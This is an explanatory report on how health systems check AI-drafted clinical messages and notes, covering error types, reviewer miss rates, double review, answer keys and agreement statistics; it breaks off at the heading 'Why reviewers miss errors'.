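# Two Human Reviewers for AI-Drafted Clinical Messages: Safety and Cost

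## AI-drafted clinical messages and how they are checked

An AI draft is clinical text that a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes for a clinician to check before anyone sends or files it. Large US health systems began trying such drafts for patient messages in 2023, mainly to reduce the time doctors and nurses spend writing. The models make mistakes, so one clinician usually reads each draft, corrects it and signs it. The people running such a service have to decide whether that check is safe enough or whether a second person should read the same drafts independently, and which messages would justify the extra staff time.

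### The four main kinds of text

Much of the research concerns replies to messages that patients send through a patient portal, a website or app where they can see parts of their record and write to their care team. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems have a portal, and that patients use it to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose over those years, so the messages seem to have added to the existing workload.

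A hospital discharge summary typically sets out the patient's diagnoses, what happened on the ward, medicines, allergies, test results and plans for follow-up. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* notes that the job often falls to one clinician, who did not witness all of the care and has to piece it together from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and laboratory results. Anyone checking an AI draft has to work from the same scattered records. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital, one in each pair written by a physician and the other by a model built into the record system. It found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

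After an outpatient appointment, the specialist writes a clinic letter recording the diagnosis and the plan. In Britain these letters traditionally went to the patient's general practitioner (GP), but national guidance now favours addressing them to the patient. There is little evidence on AI drafts of these letters. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, found seven studies, only two of which used real letters.

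For visit notes, a tool that vendors call an ambient AI scribe records the consultation with the patient's consent, and a language model turns the recording into a formatted note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* explains that the clinician then reviews, edits and signs the note. Having been in the room helps the clinician check it, but their memory of the morning's first patient may have faded by the time they review the notes for signing.

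### One reply, from question to sending

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and was worried about constant nausea. In systems that draft portal replies, the software sends the patient's message to a language model, along with standing instructions (the prompt) and whatever part of the medical record the hospital has made available. That part can be small. In the primary care service that *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined, the model had access to the patient's medications but not to the clinic notes.

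The draft appears with the patient's message in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician can work from it or write a reply from scratch. In the nausea case, the draft suggested that the medication might require some changes in diet. The physician discarded that suggestion and asked whether the patient might be pregnant.

The method in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) measures such editing by splitting the clinician's reply into sentences and looking for each one in the draft. Content that appears in both is a match, content that only the clinician wrote is an addition, and the rest of the draft is a deletion. By that count, the diet advice is a deletion and the pregnancy question is an addition. The physician could see the diet advice in the draft and doubt it, but had to think of the pregnancy question unprompted.

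Many edits are more mundane. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng En Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

The clinician then sends the reply, and usually nobody else reads it before the patient does. The sender is not always a doctor, as the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed also included nurses, medical assistants and pharmacists. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in this position "the final filter". It also warns that the arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AHRQ links this bias particularly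 to time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that led health systems to offer drafts.

### How widely clinicians use the drafts

AI drafting is most common for visit notes. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 1,680 hospitals reported using AI to document visits in 2025, 983 to write portal messages and 793 to write discharge summaries for patients. The weighted shares are 73%, 42% and 34%, respectively. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers hospitals that use Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had adopted an ambient scribe or was installing one.

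Surveys of doctors show lower use than surveys of hospitals, because a hospital can own a tool that few of its doctors use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February 2026, 19% of 1,342 physicians said they used AI to draft portal replies, up from 9% in 2024. In the same survey, 30% said they used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

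In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 British GPs who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* were using AI scribes. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs were using them and another 23% had done so in the past. Growth in use may explain some of the gap, but both surveys were online, and GPs who already use scribes may be more likely to respond.

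Clinicians mostly do not use the AI drafts they are shown in patient portals. In the best-documented case, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Patients sent more than 55,000 messages in that period, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and changes to the prompt raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

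Results look similar in the pilots that Hu and colleagues collected. Use of the drafts was 12% in a pilot with 21,323 drafts and averaged 20% in another with 9,621. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that brought in 17 nurses, yet clinicians there used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending.

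Most of these pilots used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and current models may well do better. The Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 real conversations and tried Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They still found AI replies that were too long, lacked follow-up questions or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

If staff use one draft in five, 1,000 drafts produce only about 200 messages that contain AI text, and the worst drafts are presumably among the 800 that staff discard. The error rate per draft offered is therefore a different measure from the error rate per message sent, and a health system comparing its own figures with published ones has to know which measure each uses.

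### Kinds of error

Five kinds of error recur in AI drafts. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The draft contradicts the record | The record lists 5 mg of a blood pressure drug, and the draft gives the dose as 10 mg |
| Unsupported addition | Nothing in the record or conversation backs the statement | "As we discussed in May, please cut down on salt", when no such discussion took place |
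| Omission | Something the message needed is missing | A patient asks for a refill and mentions chest tightness, and the draft deals only with the refill |
| Outdated advice | The advice was once right and no longer is | A 46-year-old American reads that bowel cancer screening starts at 50, although US guidance lowered the age to 45 in 2021 |
| False reassurance | The wording makes a risk seem smaller than it is | "This is nothing to worry about", in reply to a patient whose mole has changed colour |

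Sheldon and colleagues describe a test on invented orthopaedic cases in which two versions of ChatGPT added unrequested and sometimes inaccurate details, such as specific dates for removing a cast. In another test, on letters about cosmetic surgery, ChatGPT labelled every complication "rare", including the common ones. A patient might consent to an operation because of this false reassurance. The nausea reply made an error of omission by not asking about pregnancy.

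How often an error occurs and how much harm it could do are separate matters. Suppose 40 drafts in 1,000 misspell a clinic's name and one gives a tenfold overdose of insulin. Counting errors alone would make the misspellings look like the bigger problem. Among the 141 British GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* who were using scribes, 45 said that errors occurred often or always, but only 20 said that errors with significant to critical implications occurred that often. These figures are the doctors' impressions, not counts from audited notes. Hu and colleagues cite a simulation in which radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Judging safety from either number also requires knowing how many of the dangerous drafts a reviewer would have stopped.

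### Ways of reviewing and ways of counting

A reviewer is a person who checks a draft. In single review, one reviewer checks it before release. Nearly all the workflows described so far use single review, and the clinician who checks the draft normally also signs it.

In an independent double review, two people check the same draft without first seeing each other's findings. If a nurse and a doctor each read the blood pressure message alone, each has a separate chance to notice the 10 mg. If the nurse instead forwards the draft with the note "dose corrected, the rest is fine", the doctor does a primed review, which is a second check by someone who already knows what the first person concluded. The doctor will probably check the dose more carefully than everything else. A colleague who opens a draft that already contains the first reviewer's changes is also doing a primed review.

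Two independent reviewers will sometimes disagree, and someone must settle the disagreement before the message can be sent. This step is called arbitration, and a third person often makes the decision. Medical researchers routinely use this arrangement in their own work. Sheldon and colleagues had two people independently screen every candidate study for their review and a third resolve the conflicts. Guo and colleagues also screened in pairs but settled disagreements by consensus, which requires discussion but no third person.

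Three measures describe how well any of these arrangements works. All three require scoring the reviewers against an agreed list of the true errors.

Suppose clinicians decide to use 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain one error each. The reviewer corrects 20 of the errors and overlooks 30. The miss rate is the share of true errors left uncorrected, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The residual error rate is the number of errors still present per 1,000 messages after all review, here 30. These numbers are invented, but a 60% miss rate is plausible. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a small experiment in which primary care doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

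A false alarm is a flag on text that was correct. If the reviewer also queries a correct dose in 10 of the other 950 drafts, that adds 10 false alarms, each of which takes some time to sort out. If the reviewer instead replaces all ten correct doses with wrong ones, the residual error rate rises from 30 to 40.

Leaving such new mistakes aside, the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

residual errors per 1,000 messages = errors per 1,000 drafts × miss rate

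With 50 errors per 1,000 drafts and a miss rate of 0.6, 30 errors remain in the messages sent. A better model that makes only 25 errors would reduce that to 15, and so would a second reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed. The case for a second reviewer weakens as the drafts improve, because there are fewer errors left to catch. These figures assume a constant miss rate, but AHRQ warns that clinicians can become less vigilant when a system rarely errs. In that case, a better model would remove fewer errors from the messages sent than calculated.

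Any gain from a second reviewer has to be weighed against the time that drafts were supposed to save. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the Dartmouth team, says his colleagues estimate a time saving of about 25% on shorter messages, and he guesses that a draft helps substantially only when the physician edits less than 30% of it. A second full reading could easily use up that saving, so a health system would need good reason to think that the second reader catches errors that matter. No trial appears to have assigned AI-drafted patient messages to one reviewer or two and compared the results. Much of the evidence comes from other checking tasks, such as two radiologists reading the same scan, which involve looking for a shadow on an image rather than a question missing from a message.

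## Deciding what counts as an error before scoring reviewers

In the example of 1,000 drafts, we already knew there were 50 errors. In a real service, somebody has to read the drafts and list the statements that are wrong before anyone can calculate what share a reviewer missed. Researchers call a list of errors that experts have agreed on an adjudicated reference standard. Two careful teams can produce lists of very different lengths from the same drafts, so the rules they follow matter.

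### How much the instructions change the count

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an audit of three commercial AI scribes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products, drawn from recordings of doctors with actors as patients, a US collection of clinic visits and scenarios they wrote themselves. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and 5,898 candidates passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then compared each candidate with the transcript and were told to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 candidates, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

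The team then took 1,295 of the candidates from a sample of 115 notes. They told the stricter of the two models to keep any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Who checked, and under which instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
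| Other model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tie-breaker, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore look mostly sound or almost all faulty, depending on one paragraph of instructions. The lenient list contains everything that the two models and the tie-breaker upheld, plus 889 more items. The share of candidates upheld rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%. Such an error hardly matters in a short portal reply, but it could matter in a discharge summary if a GP looks for medicine changes under one heading and finds nothing there.

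Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates had survived. One upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors and the other 12 of 12. But they also judged every rejected candidate to be an error, nine in one sample and four in the other. Their own threshold may have been closer to the lenient one, or people who are asked to check a flag may tend to accept it. The study can't separate these explanations. A team that wants to know should include some correct statements among those its experts judge.

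Human scorers also differ when they apply different criteria. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, had two physicians score the same 100 AI answers to questions about patients' records. One accepted an answer if its core was right and passed 26, while the other required complete agreement with the reference answer and passed 13. One disputed answer gave a single cancer screening recommendation where the reference listed five.

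Scribe vendors have found similar gaps in their own products. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's preprint (Bergman and colleagues, 2026) that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed errors in about three quarters of the faulty notes, which would be a strong argument for a second reviewer. That argument fails if the automated reviewer was mostly flagging trivial errors. The vendor did not publish its full method, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

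NHS England's guidance tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but there is no standard way to produce one. Buyers therefore cannot compare one supplier's rate with another's unless they also have the instructions used to produce each rate.

The standard also changes the apparent value of a second reviewer. Suppose the 50 errors in the earlier example came from a strict list, so that a second reviewer who catches half of what the first one missed removes 15. A lenient list of the same drafts might have 400 errors, of which the first reviewer corrects 100, and the second would then remove 150. Most of the additional 135 would probably be things no patient would notice. (These numbers are invented.)

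### Writing the rules

The rules have to cover cases where sensible clinicians disagree, and they often disagree about inferences. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators objected to the word "bilious" in a clinician's note because the patient never said it. The lead clinician confirmed this from the recording but thought the doctor might just use the word for ordinary vomiting. A rule on inferences can greatly change the error count. According to Fox and colleagues, one vendor's researchers cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

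Counting omissions requires a rule about what the text had to contain and where. The scribe audit counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. When the team had a model reread 40 omission candidates that the checkers had rejected, 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared somewhere in the note. For a portal reply, the rule could list what the reply must do, such as answer each question and respond to any urgent symptom.

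The team must also decide what counts as one error. By one estimate, the 618 errors in the audit were about 265 distinct mistakes, because several searches often found the same one. For scoring reviewers, it makes sense to count a wrong dose once even if it appears in two sentences, since a reviewer who notices it will probably fix both.

Finally, each error needs a severity grade. The audit used three levels. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence.

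Written definitions seem to help judges agree. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models grade the importance of clinical details. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.177 without written definitions and 0.662 with them, although the models and the details also differed between the two tests. When two clinicians applied the same definitions to errors from the scribe audit, 25 of their 32 grades matched the models' grades and the other seven were one level away.

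### Labelling separately and measuring agreement

Two experts then check each draft against the patient's record, without seeing each other's labels. They need more time than an ordinary reviewer gets and should have no stake in the result.

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) shows why it is a concern when reviewers have a stake in what they score. Stinard, an emergency physician, had built a system for answering questions about hospital records. He and two outside physicians scored 50 of its answers and 50 from a model without access to the records, without knowing which was which. His system was better by 36 percentage points on his own scores, 30 on the outside senior physician's and 2 on the outside resident's. Stinard therefore based his main result on the two outsiders' scores alone. The senior physician's result suggests that ownership does not fully explain the disagreement. The resident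 was also far more generous to the model without records, accepting 64% of its answers when the other two accepted 28% and 24%.

Measuring agreement between experts takes a second round of work. When two experts search a text for errors, each lists what they find, and nobody can count all the non-errors that both rightly ignored. A practical solution is to merge the lists, remove the experts' names, add some correct statements and have each expert separately judge every item. Each item then has two yes-or-no answers, and the results fit in a two-by-two table.

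The table below does this for the two AI models in the scribe audit, under the strict instruction. The two off-diagonal numbers come from a rounded percentage, so they may be off by a few.

| | Other model keeps | Other model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stricter model keeps** | 423 | 132 | 555 |
| **Stricter model rejects** | 680 | 4,663 | 5,343 |
| **Total** | 1,103 | 4,795 | 5,898 |

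The models agreed on 86.2% of candidates, with both keeping 423 and both rejecting 4,663. Because each model rejected most candidates, they would often have agreed by chance. The stricter model kept 9.4% of candidates and the other kept 18.7%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have kept 1.8% of candidates (0.094 × 0.187) and both would have rejected 73.6% (0.906 × 0.813), for a total agreement of 75.4%.

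Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two judges achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.862 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754), or 0.44. By a common convention, that is moderate agreement (0.41 to 0.60), below substantial (0.61 to 0.80). Of the 1,235 candidates in the table that at least one model kept, the models agreed on only about a third.

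Kappa measures consistency and not correctness. Two experts who share a mistaken belief about a drug will agree perfectly about it.

### Where clinicians agree and where they do not

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers agreed on how severe an error was. They planted errors in AI answers to health questions and had two clinical reviewers judge whether the error in each of 117 answers would change the patient's diagnosis or management. The 12 reviewers included doctors, physiotherapists, a pharmacist and four medical students.

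The pairs agreed on 81 of the 117 answers (69.2%). They agreed on 84% of answers about nine of the 13 types of error, and agreed particularly well that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds mattered. They agreed on only 13 of 36 answers (36.1%) about the other four types, which were invented evidence, overconfidence, an unsupported extra diagnosis, and over-triage (urging a patient to seek urgent care unnecessarily).

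The question probably caused much of that disagreement. An invented study can make a patient trust bad advice without changing the treatment. Most reviewers thought over-triage was unlikely to harm anyone, but a patient who goes to an emergency department with a tension headache may lose an evening and a lot of money. A severity rule for patient messages should specify whether such losses count as harm.

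These results also show how kappa can mislead. About 80% of the judgements were "yes", so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time. The pairs actually agreed on 69.2% of answers, but this implies a kappa of about 0.03, which looks like total failure. When nearly all answers are the same, a few disagreements push kappa close to zero. Errors in AI drafts may be rare enough to cause this, so a team should report the percentage agreement and the counts for all four combinations of answers as well as kappa.

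A study in Ghent, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), looked at texts closer to those a hospital would send. In it, 31 clinicians, almost all of them doctors, judged the same 30 AI summaries of discharge letters. The letters were real, but the team had altered them to protect privacy. On the median question about content, 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer. Median agreement was 91.9% for medical history but 69.4% for medication.

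The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36 across all questions, including those about layout, and individual pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.56. On content alone, a version of kappa for more than two judges was 0.221. Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the task. The AI model had instructions to "show temporary medication", and clinicians interpreted that phrase differently. In another case, vitamin D was on the admission list but not on the discharge list, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Clinicians disagreed on whether this was an unsupported addition.

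The two studies seem to disagree about medicines because they tested different things. A wrong dose is easy to recognise as serious, but it is harder to tell from a letter whether a patient has stopped a drug or someone merely forgot to list it again. The rules for an answer key should therefore cover how to handle a medicine when the record doesn't make clear whether the patient still takes it.

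Clinicians also disagree about whether a flagged item is an error. Fox and colleagues cite another 2026 paper by Bergman and colleagues, in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a statistic similar to kappa. With agreement this low, one expert's opinion is a poor substitute for a reference standard.

### Settling disagreements and recording the reasons

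Some disagreements end as soon as the experts compare their evidence, for example if one found a penicillin allergy in an old letter that the other never opened. Other disagreements are real differences of judgement, which research teams usually settle by majority vote, discussion or a third adjudicator.

For a majority vote, three experts judge every item, and an item stays on the list if at least two uphold it. The experts can't sway each other, but the team pays for a third full reading, and the only expert who opened the old letter can be outvoted. The outcome also depends on who votes. In Stinard's test, the majority accepted 40% of the answers from the model without records, well above the share either senior physician accepted, because the resident was more generous and often cast the deciding vote.

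Discussion works better when one person has missed a fact, but a consultant may win an argument with a junior colleague because of rank. The experts also have to calculate kappa before they talk, because by the end they agree on everything.

A third adjudicator looks only at the disputed items. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues used this method in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), which examined 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 had drafted to ask insurers to cover kidney drugs. Two investigators reviewed every letter separately, and a third resolved the discrepancies. This method takes little of the adjudicator's time but gives them a lot of influence. In the scribe audit, the tie-breaking model settled 812 disputes and upheld 195 candidates, nearly a third of the final list. The adjudicator never sees mistakes on which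 the first two experts agree.

For most health systems, a third adjudicator is probably the most economical choice, as long as the experts can first discuss plain questions of fact. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the items the experts agreed on.

For each decision, the team should record the rule it applied, the relevant passage in the patient's record and each expert's original answer. If someone later objects that a rule was too strict, the team can recount the errors without rereading the drafts. Fox and colleagues could compare several of their standards because they had stored each model's separate verdict.

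### Faults in existing answer keys

Text that clinicians have already written is an unreliable answer key, though using it would be faster than building a list this way. The companion study by Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of their consultations. The notes came from two public collections that researchers use to evaluate AI scribes. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. Some notes also recorded a doctor's tentative remark as a firm diagnosis.

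A rate of 100% partly reflects a strict standard, because a concise note can properly leave out things that came up in conversation. But in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, clinicians also counted more than one incorrect statement and almost four omissions per human-written note. The lead clinician rechecked two of those notes, confirmed the incorrect statements in one and found nothing wrong with the other.

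Software-generated answer keys can be worse. ClinicalBench began with machine-generated reference answers, 54 of which physicians had corrected. Stinard audited a sample of 120 questions and found that only 44% of the reference answers were fully correct. The outside physicians thought the share was even lower. One cause was that the software treated "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic one.

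Faults like these distort the scores. If the answer key omits a patient's allergy, a reviewer who correctly adds it to a draft is scored as raising a false alarm. In ClinicalBench, the AI answers were correct 59% of the time when the reference answer was wrong. Restricting the comparison to sound reference answers raised the measured advantage of Stinard's system from 35.0 to 41.4 points. A faulty key could hide the benefit of a second reviewer in the same way.

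Going back to the source helps, but it doesn't produce a perfect answer key. Fox and colleagues extracted the facts from each transcript, checked them and used them to repair the clinicians' notes, but 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest final check.

### When the reviewers supply their own answer key

A health system that wants to compare single with double review might have two reviewers read the same drafts and use their combined findings as the answer key. Double review would then always score 100%, because the key contains only what the pair found.

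Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors. Reviewer A finds 20 and reviewer B finds 18, including 8 that A also found. Together they find 30, and both miss the other 20.

| | Score against the combined list of 30 | Score against all 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A alone | 67% | 40% |
| Reviewer B alone | 60% | 36% |
| Both together | 100% | 60% |

Adding B to A raises the share of errors found by 20 percentage points, and 20 errors still reach patients. Scoring against the combined list makes the gain appear to be 33 points. Having an adjudicator remove false alarms from that list does not help, because the list still omits the errors that both reviewers missed.

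Separate experts who search the drafts themselves will find some errors but overlook others. Statistical methods can estimate how many errors no one found, but they require assumptions about how reviewers' mistakes overlap.

A planted error avoids the problem because the team knows where it is. If a team changes 5 mg to 50 mg in a draft, the error counts even if nobody finds it. Experiments that test doctors on AI drafts use planted errors for this reason.

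Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that the drawback of planted errors is that they are less representative of the mistakes models actually make. They used software to check that each error was plausible and could affect care, but the clinical reviewers said in about a fifth of their judgements that the error would not change diagnosis or management.

Omissions are especially hard to plant because clinical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The omissions that passed are therefore more complete than many real ones, in which part of the information remains under another heading.

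The draft can also contain errors that nobody planted. Catching one would count as a false alarm unless experts had adjudicated the whole text. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the test, or if planted errors are much more common than real ones. If the test uses live messages, someone has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient.

A team cannot use planted errors to estimate how often real drafts contain errors, because it chooses how many to plant. To estimate errors per 1,000 drafts, a health system needs a sample of ordinary drafts with an adjudicated list of their errors. It can use a second set, with planted errors, to estimate how often reviewers miss each kind of error. Multiplying the error rate by the miss rate gives the rate of errors left after review only if both sets use the same definitions of error and severity.

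## Measuring what one reviewer misses

The earlier figure, that doctors missed two thirds of faulty drafts, comes from an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, then edited and "sent" the replies, none of which went to a real patient. Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error.

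### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

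Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to make an adequate correction. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited the text but left the error in. A health system that monitors only whether clinicians edit their drafts would count the edited replies as properly reviewed.

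Nevertheless, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful in the survey afterwards, and 90% called them trustworthy. According to PcMED Project, 70% called them accurate. Fifteen of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use. Only one doctor had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply with an error in it.

Twenty doctors is a small sample. If 13 out of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true miss rates that fit the data) is 43% to 82%. More doctors would narrow that range, but the study would still have only four errors, and another four might be much easier or harder to spot. Some doctors may also have noticed the misspelled medicine and left it uncorrected because the patient would know what it meant.

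The artificial setting could have led the doctors to miss more errors or fewer than they would in practice. They may have taken less care because no patient could come to harm, and they did not know the patients. But 4 of the 18 drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than in an ordinary inbox. Biro and colleagues suspected that even 14 sound drafts were enough to make the doctors less vigilant, so doctors might be less vigilant still in practice.

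The experiment also had doctors edit every draft, whereas staff in real pilots discarded about four in five. A clinician who writes a reply from scratch is less likely to repeat the draft's mistake. The two-thirds figure therefore applies best to drafts that a clinician has decided to use, and is rough even then. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger group.

### What reviewers fix in discharge documents

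*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October 2026, reports a trial that measured what doctors corrected in documents for real patients in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either discharge documents that staff assembled from templates or drafts from a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

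Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. To take an example from outside the trial, "RTA" in a child's notes can stand for a road traffic accident or for renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder. A doctor who has just examined the child will probably notice an invented symptom, but a wrong expansion looks like a harmless clarification, and the doctor has to check the original note to see that it changed the meaning.

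Overall, the clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45%. This average is not much use, because it differs from the miss rate for each kind of error and depends on the mix of the two. Equally careful doctors would miss a much smaller share of errors in a health system whose model rarely expands abbreviations.

None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the trial's assessors rated as seriously consequential. This is reassuring and suggests that most of the errors the doctors missed were minor. But 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors, and the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The trial also took place at a single centre and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

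*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on real cases. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI, took an hour's break and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found six with omissions and one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced doctor left it in.

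The team compared the omissions with the notes the doctors had written without AI, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the doctor had left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. It also means that many of these doctors would probably not have added the detail when reviewing a draft, whether or not it mattered.

The table shows these results alongside the ketoacidosis result. The intervals were calculated as if each chance to catch an error were independent of the others, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

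| Error | Missed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug (portal reply) | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation (paediatric discharge) | 16 of 22 | 52% to 87% |
| Unsupported addition (paediatric discharge) | 4 of 22 | 7% to 39% |
| Invented splint and dressing (Seoul discharge note) | 1 of 6 | 3% to 56% |

One reviewer can therefore be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another. The difference between the two rows from the paediatric trial is too large to be due to chance, and the same clinicians were working on the same kind of document in both.

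### How much a single review improves a draft

A reviewer who misses many errors can still make a document much better. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, using six simulated patients. Seventeen doctors completed the study. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced scored its overall quality out of ten.

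| Document | Unedited AI draft | Doctor alone | AI draft edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Only one specialist scored each case, and a quality score does not measure how many errors remained. Still, the edited drafts scored higher than both alternatives.

Editing had much less effect in Seoul. Three emergency physicians rated the notes out of five, and editing slightly lowered the average scores for correctness, from 4.45 to 4.38, and completeness, from 4.34 to 4.23, though it made the notes more concise. The raters did not agree very well about correctness, so I would not make much of the 0.07 drop. Still, a reviewer can evidently delete useful text along with the padding.

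Neither study supports using the amount of editing as a measure of safety. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. When doctors assessed 356 drafts for errors, they had no concerns about 68% of them, so some of the unedited notes must have been fine as they were. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, and much of that variation could be a matter of style.

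The Davis doctors reviewed 356 drafts from their own appointments and rated 19 (5.3%) as containing an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The true figure could be higher, because the doctors may have overlooked some errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

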